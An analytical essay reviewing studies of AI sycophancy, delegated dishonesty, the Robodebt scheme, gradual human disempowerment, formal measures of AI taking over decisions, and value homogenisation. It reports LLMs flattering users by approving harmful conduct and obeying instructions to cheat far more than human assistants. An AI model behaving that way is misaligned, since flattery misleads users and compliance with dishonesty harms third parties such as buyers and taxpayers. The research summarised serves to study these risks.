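Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often LLMs approve of what their users did or plan to do. They gave 11,587 messages to 11 LLMs, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and had another LLM classify the replies. The messages came in three sets:

- **Requests for advice:** 3,027 open questions about personal matters. People who answered them approved of the conduct in 39 per cent of cases, and the LLMs' rate was 48 per cent higher on average.
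- **Quarrels:** 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong and readers vote on it. In all of these posts the readers had voted against the writer. The LLMs took the writer's side in 51 per cent.
- **Harmful acts:** 6,560 statements about conduct such as forging a supervisor's signature. The LLMs approved in 47 per cent.

According to the article's headline figure, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The figure seems to be in percentage points, since it is about the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the LLMs approved of the user's actions in about 87 per cent of the requests for advice.

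These rates exclude replies that neither approved nor disapproved. A typical LLM took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts, so approving of 47 per cent of those means approving of roughly a tenth of the full set, which is still a lot of harmful acts. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval, so the excluded replies may have encouraged some users too.

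The comparison with Reddit also makes humans look better than they are. Their approval rate for the quarrels is zero because the researchers picked posts that the majority had condemned, but an individual reader would sometimes have disagreed with the majority. The article reports similar results with other baselines, including the judgements of paid online workers.

### Does approval stop people from apologising?

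Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval.

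| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the real conflicts, where people knew the other person and had already formed a view. There, willingness to make amends fell by half a point, or about 10 per cent. In messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after the AI disapproved of what they had done, compared with 50 per cent after it approved. Writing a message for researchers is closer to conduct than giving a rating, but the experiments did not check whether participants later apologised to the other person.

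The experiments compared an approving AI with a disapproving one. In the real conflicts, willingness to make amends averaged roughly 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after approval. Without a comparison group that consulted no one, we can't tell whether approval made people less willing to make amends, disapproval made them more willing, or both.

Participants reacted similarly when they believed that a person had written the reply. A friend who always takes one's side would presumably have a similar effect, and people have always had such friends, but they can get approval from a chatbot more often and more easily. Participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back, so companies that compete for users have a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable.

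Participants became more certain that they had little to take responsibility for, which doesn't show that they cared less about taking responsibility. This may be partly because the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. These people's survey answers about how important it is to apologise after hurting somebody might not change, even as fewer of them apologised.

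### Cheating without asking for it

A user still has to tell a lie that a chatbot approves of, but someone who delegates a task to AI can avoid telling the lie themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a standard test of honesty. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and received one US cent for every point they reported. An honest person earned about 35 cents on average, and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents.

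The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll in person | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

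Köbis and colleagues explain this by the *moral cost* of cheating, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to state that a two should become a six, while one who uses the dial can ask for profit without telling the machine to lie for it. The results were very similar in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

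The 15 per cent needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven positions was fully honest. Somebody who turned it at random would count as honest about 14 per cent of the time, whereas somebody who typed in random numbers would almost certainly count as a cheat. So the categories aren't equally strict in every row. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers, and when they relabelled the dial, so this difference can't fully explain them.

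The explanation for this finding is less certain than the finding itself. Honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent even among people who had to spell out each false report, which the researchers did not expect. Vagueness can't explain that drop, because those instructions were explicit. Delegating the task may itself make cheating easier, perhaps because another person or a machine tells the lie. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern.

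### Assistants who refuse

In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a die-roll task in ordinary language, some for a human assistant and some for an LLM. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants asked humans to cheat about as often as they asked LLMs. However, across this task and a later one about taxes, human assistants obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The LLMs obeyed about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

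If 100 car dealers each told an assistant to conceal an accident, and the refusal rates were the same, 60 to 75 human assistants would refuse, but as few as five LLMs would. The dealers' values would be identical either way, but buyers would hear many more lies if the assistants were LLMs. Much of a society's honesty may depend on people like the human assistants, whose refusals nobody records because the lie is never told.

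The tax task was designed to be more like everyday life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare it and pay 35 per cent to the Red Cross. Here they did want machines to under-report slightly more than humans, intending an LLM to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human 85.0 per cent. Köbis and colleagues note that this two-point difference, though small for one person, could matter a great deal for a country's tax revenue.

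The team also tried adding warnings to the instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed directly after the user's request. In this report's terms, stating a value worked less well than stating a norm. This is a problem for developers because they can't write a separate ban for every possible lie. The experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. The same team also ran all the replications reported in the article.

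Delegation can also improve conduct. Köbis and colleagues cite work by de Melo and colleagues, who found that people cooperated more when they programmed a machine to act for them than when they acted directly. The proposed reason was that programming in advance makes the immediate selfish gain less prominent. Köbis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, in which delegating to artificial agents encouraged people to contribute to avoiding a shared loss.

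These results are compatible with the cheating experiments. A person who sets a general policy before any money is at stake may choose a fairer one than she would follow in the moment, but setting a dial marked "profit" doesn't require her to choose a policy about honesty. If the car dealer's software required her to decide on the first day whether it should always mention accidents, she might well say yes and then keep to that policy more reliably than if she decided again with each buyer in front of her.

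### How an institution treats a single case fairly

Large institutions delegate nearly all their decisions, so their fairness depends on how individual cases are handled far from the people who set the policy. Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payments because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. Three practices can put this right. *Discretion* allows the officer to waive a penalty that the rule prescribes but the circumstances make unreasonable. If the office must give *reasons*, the woman can see what the decision was based on and point out that it left out her hospital stay. *Appeal* allows someone who did not make the decision to review the facts and overturn it.

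Reasons, appeals and discretion depend on one another. An appeal is hard to write without reasons to dispute, and a reviewer without discretion can only confirm that the officer applied the rule. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* makes a similar argument about AI in government, which it considers legitimate only if identifiable people remain in charge and decisions are transparent enough to contest. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* adds a claim that is harder to test, that a person who decides a case also acknowledges the person affected as someone worth deciding about.

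An officer who can make exceptions can make them for people she likes. Automated systems at least apply the same rule to everyone. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, from a Senate inquiry into AI, says automation could make decisions more efficient, accurate and consistent. In some of the forms of automation it lists, the system only recommends a decision or guides a human through the facts.

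However, a human signature doesn't guarantee that a human decided. Suppose an officer has 80 cases in an eight-hour day, or six minutes per case, each with a recommendation from an AI system. If it takes 30 minutes to read a file properly, she can read at most 16. Approving a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation that her manager will see, so she signs all 80. On paper she has as much discretion as before, but she has little time or incentive to use it. When the woman from the hospital asks for reasons, the officer can only give her the score. If the appeal reviewer works from the same score under the same time pressure, the appeal will probably fail too.

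### Robodebt

The best documented case of an institution removing these protections is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the current sense, but it is relevant because it took over work that officials used to do. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Department of Human Services designed it to cover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and relied heavily on *income averaging*.

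A simplified example shows what averaging does. A student works for the first half of the year, earning A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The tax office knows only that she earned A$13,000 that year. The system divides this by 26 and concludes that she earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she claimed benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150, the supposed overpayment is

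0.5 × (500 − 150) × 13 = A$2,275.

She owes nothing. The method gives the right answer for people with steady incomes, which people who need benefits for part of a year are unlikely to have. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, notes that the departments already held data that contradicted the assumption of stable earnings.

The student would then have had to prove the department wrong, perhaps with payslips from years before. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the official inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016. The government did not announce the end of debts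 based solely on averaging until November 2019.

Carney puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, or about A$2,200 per debt, and a further settlement in 2025 brought the cost to A$2.4 billion. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The inquiry found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", a verdict the government quotes in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

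### Which failures came from automation?

The unlawful part of Robodebt did not need a computer, as BTW Media points out in an analysis of the scheme. A clerk could divide an annual income by 26 by hand, and the result would prove just as little. The scheme went ahead even though people working on the policy had identified the need for a change in the law. Making recipients disprove their debts was also a policy choice. Carney cites an article in which Henman blames the culture of the public service and denies that Robodebt was a technological failure.

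But IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Robodebt inquiry as calling automation a "key factor in the harm" because it removed the human element. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the inquiry also found that the system's rules allowed only the defined actions, which left no room for discretion. We can separate the two choices by asking what would probably have happened under each combination.

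| | Officers check each case | The system sends notices unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **A debt requires proof of fortnightly income** | Few false debts, slow recovery | Many unnecessary queries, but no debt without proof |
| **An average counts as proof** | False debts, limited by the number of staff | Robodebt |

On this reading, the debts were unlawful because of the policy, and automation made them numerous and hard to stop. Officers carrying out the same policy without automation (the lower-left cell) would still have caused an injustice. But an officer who phoned a student would hear that she was unemployed from January, and after enough such calls someone might refuse to continue. The behaviour of the human assistants in the cheating experiments suggests that such refusals are plausible, though officials who fear for their careers may be more obedient than those assistants, who stood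 to lose only a few cents.

The failure of appeals seems to have had less to do with software. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that many first-level tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. Each ruling could cancel the debt of the person who appealed, but the system kept applying the same method to everybody else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions and that officials bring them to department heads' attention, which suggests that neither had happened reliably. Automation made this existing weakness worse, because a tribunal that can keep up with a bad official by correcting one case at a time cannot keep up with 20,000 notices a week.

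So the institution could stop practising fairness without anyone renouncing it. Ministers could still speak of fairness to taxpayers, and staff could still believe in it, while no one was in a position to apply it to the student. But the case can't show that AI necessarily has this effect. A system that flagged the student's income for an officer to check might have caught real overpayments and left her alone.

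### Does AI degrade institutions in general?

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey think the problem is much wider than bad schemes. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), they argue that institutions depend on relationships among their members. Working together broadens people's views and commits them more to a shared purpose, which helps the institution adapt when circumstances change. In their view, AI systems as currently designed weaken these features by undermining trust in knowledge, keeping people from developing their own abilities, cutting short decision-making, and isolating people from each other. They conclude that deploying AI in an institution sets it on a gradual decline.

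In physics, a half-life is the time it takes for half of a quantity to decay. Courts and universities have no comparable quantity to measure, so only its premises can support this claim about tendencies.

The premise about relationships is plausible but incomplete, because contact with other people can lead someone to obey as well as to question. Robodebt partly supports the premise, since the scheme removed the conversations in which officials would have learned that the averages were wrong. But it also involved many people who worked together in departments and tribunals. Carney describes an almost total breakdown of the institutional checks, and most of the people operating those checks were not using AI.

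The evidence is mixed on whether AI cuts deliberation short. Sycophantic chatbots focus people on their own side of a quarrel, and compliant LLMs replace colleagues who might have refused a request. But the Habermas Machine added a round of criticism and revision. Its users never spoke to each other, however, which Hartzog and Silbey might count as isolation. The Knight First Amendment Institute takes the more moderate view that computing has always helped citizens learn and communicate while also providing tools of control.

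Even if both premises hold, the conclusion depends on how an institution uses AI. Judges who use it to find precedents still argue with each other, but a court may soon have judges who can't write a judgment if AI drafts all of them. Hartzog and Silbey limit their claim to current designs, so a better design would not refute it. The argument is strongest where AI replaces the work that teaches people to judge. For example, a benefits officer who has never investigated a case without an AI recommendation may not recognize when one is wrong.

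### What if institutions no longer need people?

Hartzog and Silbey examine what happens inside institutions, while Jan Kulveit and colleagues ask why institutions serve outsiders at all. They argue that economies and governments have done so because they needed people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers, so those who run them have had reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI can do the work, those reasons weaken, and competition favours institutions that stop waiting for slow and expensive human judgement. People might keep the vote but lose most of their influence, without a machine rebellion or any single decision to exclude them. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment* and think it could become permanent, possibly even leading to human extinction.

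History partly supports the premise that institutions treat people well because they need them. Governments that live on oil revenue have often been less responsive to their citizens than governments that depend on taxes. But need alone doesn't produce good treatment, since slave owners needed slaves and treated them terribly. The ability to strike, leave or rebel protected workers because it let them withhold what others needed. People who aren't needed can also be treated well. Many countries support people with severe disabilities who will never work, and shared values are an obvious part of the reason. A defender of the argument can reply that these people have relatives who work and vote. There has never been a society in which hardly anyone's labour is needed, so neither side knows how long such support would last in one.

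Kulveit and colleagues forecast that AI will replace most of what people contribute, and their argument requires this to be true very broadly. If a country still depends on people for even a few essential jobs, the people who do those jobs keep some leverage, though the rest of the population may not.

People might also use AI to defend their interests. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical legislature in which millions of personal AI systems, each trained on one citizen's beliefs and preferences, debate and vote on that citizen's behalf. This could give people who have no time for politics a say. But the proxies would have to be faithful, and an adviser that mostly tells its user what he wants to hear is unlikely to represent him faithfully. The legislature would also have to control the police, the army and the budget. If these no longer depend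 on citizens' cooperation, even a perfectly representative vote may be easy to ignore.

Robodebt illustrates the worry on a small scale, since people on benefits have little economic leverage and the scheme ran for years at their expense. It is also the best reply to the worry, because tribunals, a court case, journalists and a public inquiry eventually helped people whose labour the state did not particularly need. These human institutions acted on legal and moral standards, and it is unclear whether they would act the same way if AI did most of their work too.

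### Counting who can decide

Measuring disempowerment would make arguments about it easier to settle. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, proposes a way to do this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would end this power. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

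One example is a panel of three that decides benefit appeals by majority vote. In the table, A, B and C are people, and X, Y and Z are AI systems with a vote.

| Members | Minimal decisive coalitions | With people only | With AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | AB, AC, BC | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, X | AB, AX, BX | 1 | 0 |
| A, X, Y | AX, AY, XY | 0 | 1 |
| X, Y, Z | XY, XZ, YZ | 0 | 3 |

The minimal coalitions always have two members, but their composition changes. By the third row, A can no longer decide anything without the agreement of an AI system, while the two AI systems, X and Y, can outvote her, even though an official could still truthfully report that the panel includes a human.

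Moon and Boudreaux call the change in this example *AI enfranchisement*. Human agency can also shrink through *disenfranchisement*, when an institution drops people from the decision, as Robodebt did with the officers who would have checked each debt. The last route is *agenda control*. Suppose A, B and C keep all three votes, but an AI system chooses their options and never includes cancelling a debt. Counting votes gives the same result as in the first row, but no group of humans can cancel the debt. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this route the most subtle because people wouldn't know about the options they had lost.

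The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides every question. Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might not recover from it: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. But a single minimal coalition is not by itself a sign that AI has taken over. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, made up of all 12 jurors, and a dictatorship has only one, made up of the dictator. The measure is informative about human agency only if we also know who belongs to the coalition.

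The answer also depends on which decision one examines. No official took part in issuing a single Robodebt notice, so a count of the notices officials decided would show that humans had lost control. But ministers and senior officials could stop the whole scheme whenever they chose, and in 2019 the government did. Power had moved from many people to a few, which calls for different safeguards than losing power to machines would.

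The greatest difficulty is that coalitions describe only formal power. The officer with 80 cases a day belongs to every coalition that can stop a payment, although she decides almost nothing. Boudreaux therefore suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have, and how wide the system's authority is. Override rates alone are ambiguous, since officers who reject only 2 per cent of recommendations may be inattentive or may have an excellent system. An institution could find out which by adding 50 deliberately wrong recommendations to the officers' work and stopping them before they affect anyone. Officers who catch 45 of them are still deciding, while those who catch only five are signing as a formality.

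## Do people who use the same AI systems come to value the same things?

A few companies supply most of the AI systems in use, so a benefits officer, a car dealer and the dealer's customers may all take advice from the same one. If each of them moves a little towards the advice, their values could become more alike even if they never speak to each other. Their values could also move apart if the advice mostly matches what each of them already thinks.

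### A simple model

Imagine a scale from −5 to 5. People at −5 always put kindness before honesty, and people at 5 always put honesty before kindness. A person at x consults an AI whose advice reflects the position m, and moves a fraction w of the way towards it:

x′ = (1 − w)x + wm.

Each round multiplies the person's distance from m by 1 − w. The distance between any two people shrinks by the same factor, since both move towards the same point. If w is 0.05, then after ten rounds the population's spread and the distance between its average and m are both about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) of what they were.

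A flattering AI has no fixed m. Suppose it returns each user's own view amplified by 1.5, so that someone at 2 gets advice that belongs at 3. Then

x′ = (1 − w)x + w × 1.5x = 1.025x.

After ten rounds, the spread has grown by about 28 per cent, because 1.025¹⁰ is about 1.28. The table shows what happens to three people.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average | Gap between Ann and Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
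| At the start | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| After ten rounds with an AI at 4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| After ten rounds with a flattering AI | −1.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

Real systems probably mix advice that reflects a fixed position with flattery. If a third of the advice reflects a fixed position and the rest is flattery, their effects on the spread cancel out, and the formula becomes x′ = x + wm/3. When m is 4, ten rounds move everyone up by about 0.7 points and leave them as far apart as before. A whole population can therefore change its values without its members becoming more alike.

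People also use different systems. If half consult an AI at 4 and half consult one at −4, each half becomes more uniform, but after ten rounds their averages are about 3.2 points further apart. A researcher who looked only within each half would report homogenisation and miss that the society was splitting in two.

The position of m also matters. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites several studies in which LLMs, without special instructions, tended to follow the moral and cultural norms of the United States and of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. If that is still true, users in Pakistan have further to move than users in Ohio, and some of the growing differences between countries in the World Values Survey could shrink. But those studies date from 2022 to 2024, and companies have since replaced the systems tested.

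The model assumes that the effect of each round lasts, which may well be false. If people drift back to their old positions before they next consult the AI, ten rounds have no more effect than one, and the population keeps 95 per cent of its spread.

### A test with three chatbots

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether people's values move in the same direction and become more alike. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. After each dilemma, participants answered a questionnaire based on Schwartz's types of value. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text compiled from the three models' output. The researchers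 instructed the chatbots to help people think and never to recommend anything.

Compared with reading the fixed text, talking to any of the three chatbots led people to give personal values more weight relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the change came from higher ratings of power and achievement. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so some of the effect may come from thinking about the dilemma for longer.

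The chatbots gave different people very similar replies. On a measure where 1 means identical, replies from the same chatbot about the same dilemma averaged 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the messages people sent. But Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's rankings of their values became more alike, either just after the conversations or one dilemma later. This suggests that similar advice alone is not enough to produce similar values.

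By the third dilemma, people who had talked to a chatbot differed less from one another than the comparison group did in how strongly they put some values above others, though not in which values they put first. About half of this gap arose because the comparison group had become more varied, rather than because the chatbot groups had become more uniform.

The pattern resembles the mixed case in the model, in which everyone moves in the same direction and the spread doesn't change. It also suggests that using several companies' systems may not prevent a common shift. However, the study was a single session of about half an hour, and detecting a change in spread requires more people than detecting a change in an average. Teng and colleagues' chatbot did pull high and low moral ratings towards the middle, but only because they had instructed it to.

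### Writing alike and valuing alike

There is much more evidence that AI makes people's writing alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, reviewed it under three headings:

- **Language:** LLM-written college essays vary less than students' own and read more like those of affluent applicants. Posts on Reddit and scientific articles are also becoming more uniform in style.
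- **Perspective:** Indians who used an LLM to write about topics such as food produced essays more like Americans', with fewer references to local rituals and symbols. In another experiment, people who wrote with a deliberately biased LLM adopted its slant in a later survey.
- **Reasoning:** People who used ChatGPT to generate ideas had more of them and worked them out in more detail, but the ideas were more alike across people than those of people working unaided.

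Spoken language may be changing too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a finding that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. People can't paste a chatbot's text into spontaneous speech, so they must have picked these words up from the chatbot or from each other.

Most of this evidence concerns style or ideas, not values. A woman whose essay about a festival leaves out the ritual may have accepted a smoother paragraph and still value the ritual as much as ever. The experiment with the biased LLM comes closer to values, but it measured attitudes to one subject, and its designers chose the direction of the bias. Sourati and colleagues argue that people who repeatedly encounter the same framings may come to treat them as normal. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that researchers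 lack long-term studies of how regular AI use affects people's thinking.

Uniform writing could still affect shared values by changing what people expect of each other. Suppose everyone in a town has an AI system polish their messages, and they all come out tactful and fair-minded. Residents may conclude that their neighbours value tact and fairness, whether or not they do. This could make people more trusting at first, but their trust would rest on the wording of messages, and a few encounters in person might undo it.

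### What happens when the AI learns from its users

So far, the AI's position m has been fixed. But developers train AI systems on what people write and which answers they prefer, so users help set the position that then influences them. If m is always the average of the users' positions, the average never moves, but the spread still falls to 60 per cent of its starting value in ten rounds.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop can do more harm. They use *lock-in* for a state in which some beliefs or values have become dominant and persistent, while the alternatives have shrunk or vanished. Their formal model has one AI and many users, who are all trying to estimate a quantity with a true value, such as the share of used cars with hidden damage:

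1. Every user makes a new but imprecise observation.
2. The AI combines the users' estimates and reports the result to all of them.
3. Each user combines the report with their own observations, treating it as independent evidence.

The mistake is in the third step. The report already contains the user's earlier estimate, so the user counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident. The AI then learns the overconfident estimate and passes it on, and everybody counts it again.

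Whether this does lasting damage depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking it at face value. With N − 1 users, each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

Everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth if this product is 1 or less. If it is more than 1, the estimates never do, however many observations people make. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and after five trips old evidence counts about a thousandth as much as it did at first. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, and after five trips old evidence counts 1,024 times as much, so new observations hardly matter.

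Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak because, with 100 users, it holds whenever both weights exceed 0.1. But this assumes that the AI treats each additional user as a separate source of evidence. If it gave all 100 users a combined weight of 1, λ₁ would be 0.01, and the product of the two weights and the number of users would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI's report more than its stated confidence justified. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. They also leave open how far fact-checking, or knowledge that an AI gains without learning from people, would counteract the feedback loop.

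The theorem applies to questions with a true answer, and the question of how much honesty to give up for kindness may not have one. A group could still become more confident in its priorities in the same way, because each member keeps hearing the group's own view from a source that seems independent.

To study the loop's effect on opinions, the team used the LLM GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people and an authority who learned from them. The simulated people started with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including population decline and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. On all four, their opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion on Ginsburg started near 0.5 and ended around 0.9.

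Averaging can't explain that result, because it would have left the group near 0.5. The loop may amplify small majorities, but the result may also reflect the LLM's own leaning on Ginsburg, which would have affected all 101 roles it played. The simulated people were also instructed to consult the authority and told how much to trust it, whereas real people can ask someone else.

### What happened after new versions of GPT

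Qiu and colleagues then looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had over a year with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website. An LLM extracted the concepts in each conversation, and an algorithm arranged them in a tree, from broad categories to specific concepts. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

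Their measure, *lineage diversity*, takes pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. For each pair, it divides the number of concepts in the whole tree by the number in that branch, then averages the results. With T for the size of the tree and R for this average,

diversity = (log T − log R) ÷ log T.

Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. If every pair has only the trunk in common, R is 1 and diversity is 1. If each pair belongs to a branch of 100 concepts, R is 100 and diversity is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, R is 10,000 and diversity is 0.

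A small rise in the number of people asking about the same thing can lower the diversity score a good deal. If 99 per cent of the pairs are unrelated and 1 per cent are identical, R is about 101, and diversity is again about 0.5. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, which reduces the effect of copied prompts but not of a topic that is suddenly in the news.

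Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The evidence for the loop comes mainly from changes in the trend when the website switched to a new version. After each of the three switches, the trend turned downwards more sharply than chance would easily explain. Other measures of diversity gave broadly similar results for two of the switches but ambiguous results for the third. Among the heaviest users, diversity fell after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

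Several other things could have produced the drops:

- **Different users or tasks:** a new version may attract people with other interests, or lead them to use GPT-4 for one kind of work and GPT-3.5 for another. The analysis of heavy users reduces this problem but can't remove it.
- **Events:** an election or a war may have begun to dominate conversations at about the same time. With three dates, a coincidence is quite possible.
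- **Echoes:** a new version may use a narrower range of words, which users repeat in their next message without changing their minds.

The researchers say they are not certain why the drops occurred. To support the loop, they would also have to show that each new version had learned from users whom earlier versions had influenced, but the conversations don't contain that information.

Even if the loop caused the drops, they would not show that people came to agree, because the measure records which topics people write about, not their opinions on them. It treats a user who defends abortion and a user who condemns it as the same. If a whole population came to argue bitterly about only three subjects, the measure would show a large loss of diversity despite the disagreement.

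### Simulated societies that start out wrong

A simulation could in principle record what each person thinks as well as the topic, and show how small individual changes add up. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built 1,238 simulated people from real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each had the respondent's circumstances and position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (personal freedom and quality of life). The simulated people then held 3,895 conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, and kept a summary of each one in memory.

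Another LLM judged which values they expressed. The table gives percentages of the simulated people, and its last two rows use the stricter of the study's two tests.

| | Assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival-oriented at the end | 10.3 | 18.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| Moderate on both scales at the end | 19.8 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Did not express their assigned values at first | – | 55.8 | 55.4 | 67.9 |
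| Changed after the first two conversations | – | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Society appeared to change greatly even though hardly anyone in it did. This is because more than half of the simulated people failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations (third row), and the study measured drift only from that point. Most of the distortion was therefore present before the conversations could have had much influence.

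Moderates became rarer and the traditional, survival-oriented group grew, but some rare combinations, such as secular and survival-oriented values, also became more common, so values did not simply converge. The topics may have contributed, because people discussing water, wages and pensions naturally talk about security, which the judging LLM may have taken for a survival value. Atif and colleagues describe their percentages as approximate.

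When they repeated the simulation with 82 people and left out details such as age, country and religion, 71 per cent of those played by GPT-4o expressed their assigned values, up from 44 per cent. The biographical details had apparently led the LLM to replace the assigned values with views it predicted such a person would hold. This also casts doubt on the convergence on Ginsburg's legacy, since one LLM playing 100 people may not be able to keep their outlooks distinct.

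### Would agreeing more bring people closer?

If AI did make people's values more alike, it wouldn't follow that they would trust each other more. The Danish survey found that people who believed others shared their values were no more trusting than similar people who didn't. The content of the values also matters. The chatbots in the test with 200 Americans briefly raised the importance of power and achievement, which Boehnke and Boehnke associated, to some extent, with less cohesive countries. A population that converged on those values might well become less cooperative. (The participants' concern for others hardly fell, so even this is a worry about direction, not a finding about cohesion.)

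People may also go along with a common standard without thinking of it as theirs. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up groups of 24 with different proportions of people and LLMs. In each of 40 rounds, members worked in random pairs. Both partners described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

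The final descriptions were about equally uniform in groups with 12.5 per cent LLMs and in groups with 75 per cent. People led the groups with fewer LLMs, which settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", while LLMs led the other groups, where the words were more like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Yet people in the LLM-led groups agreed less with their group's description. They had adopted it largely because it was already close to what most of the group was writing.

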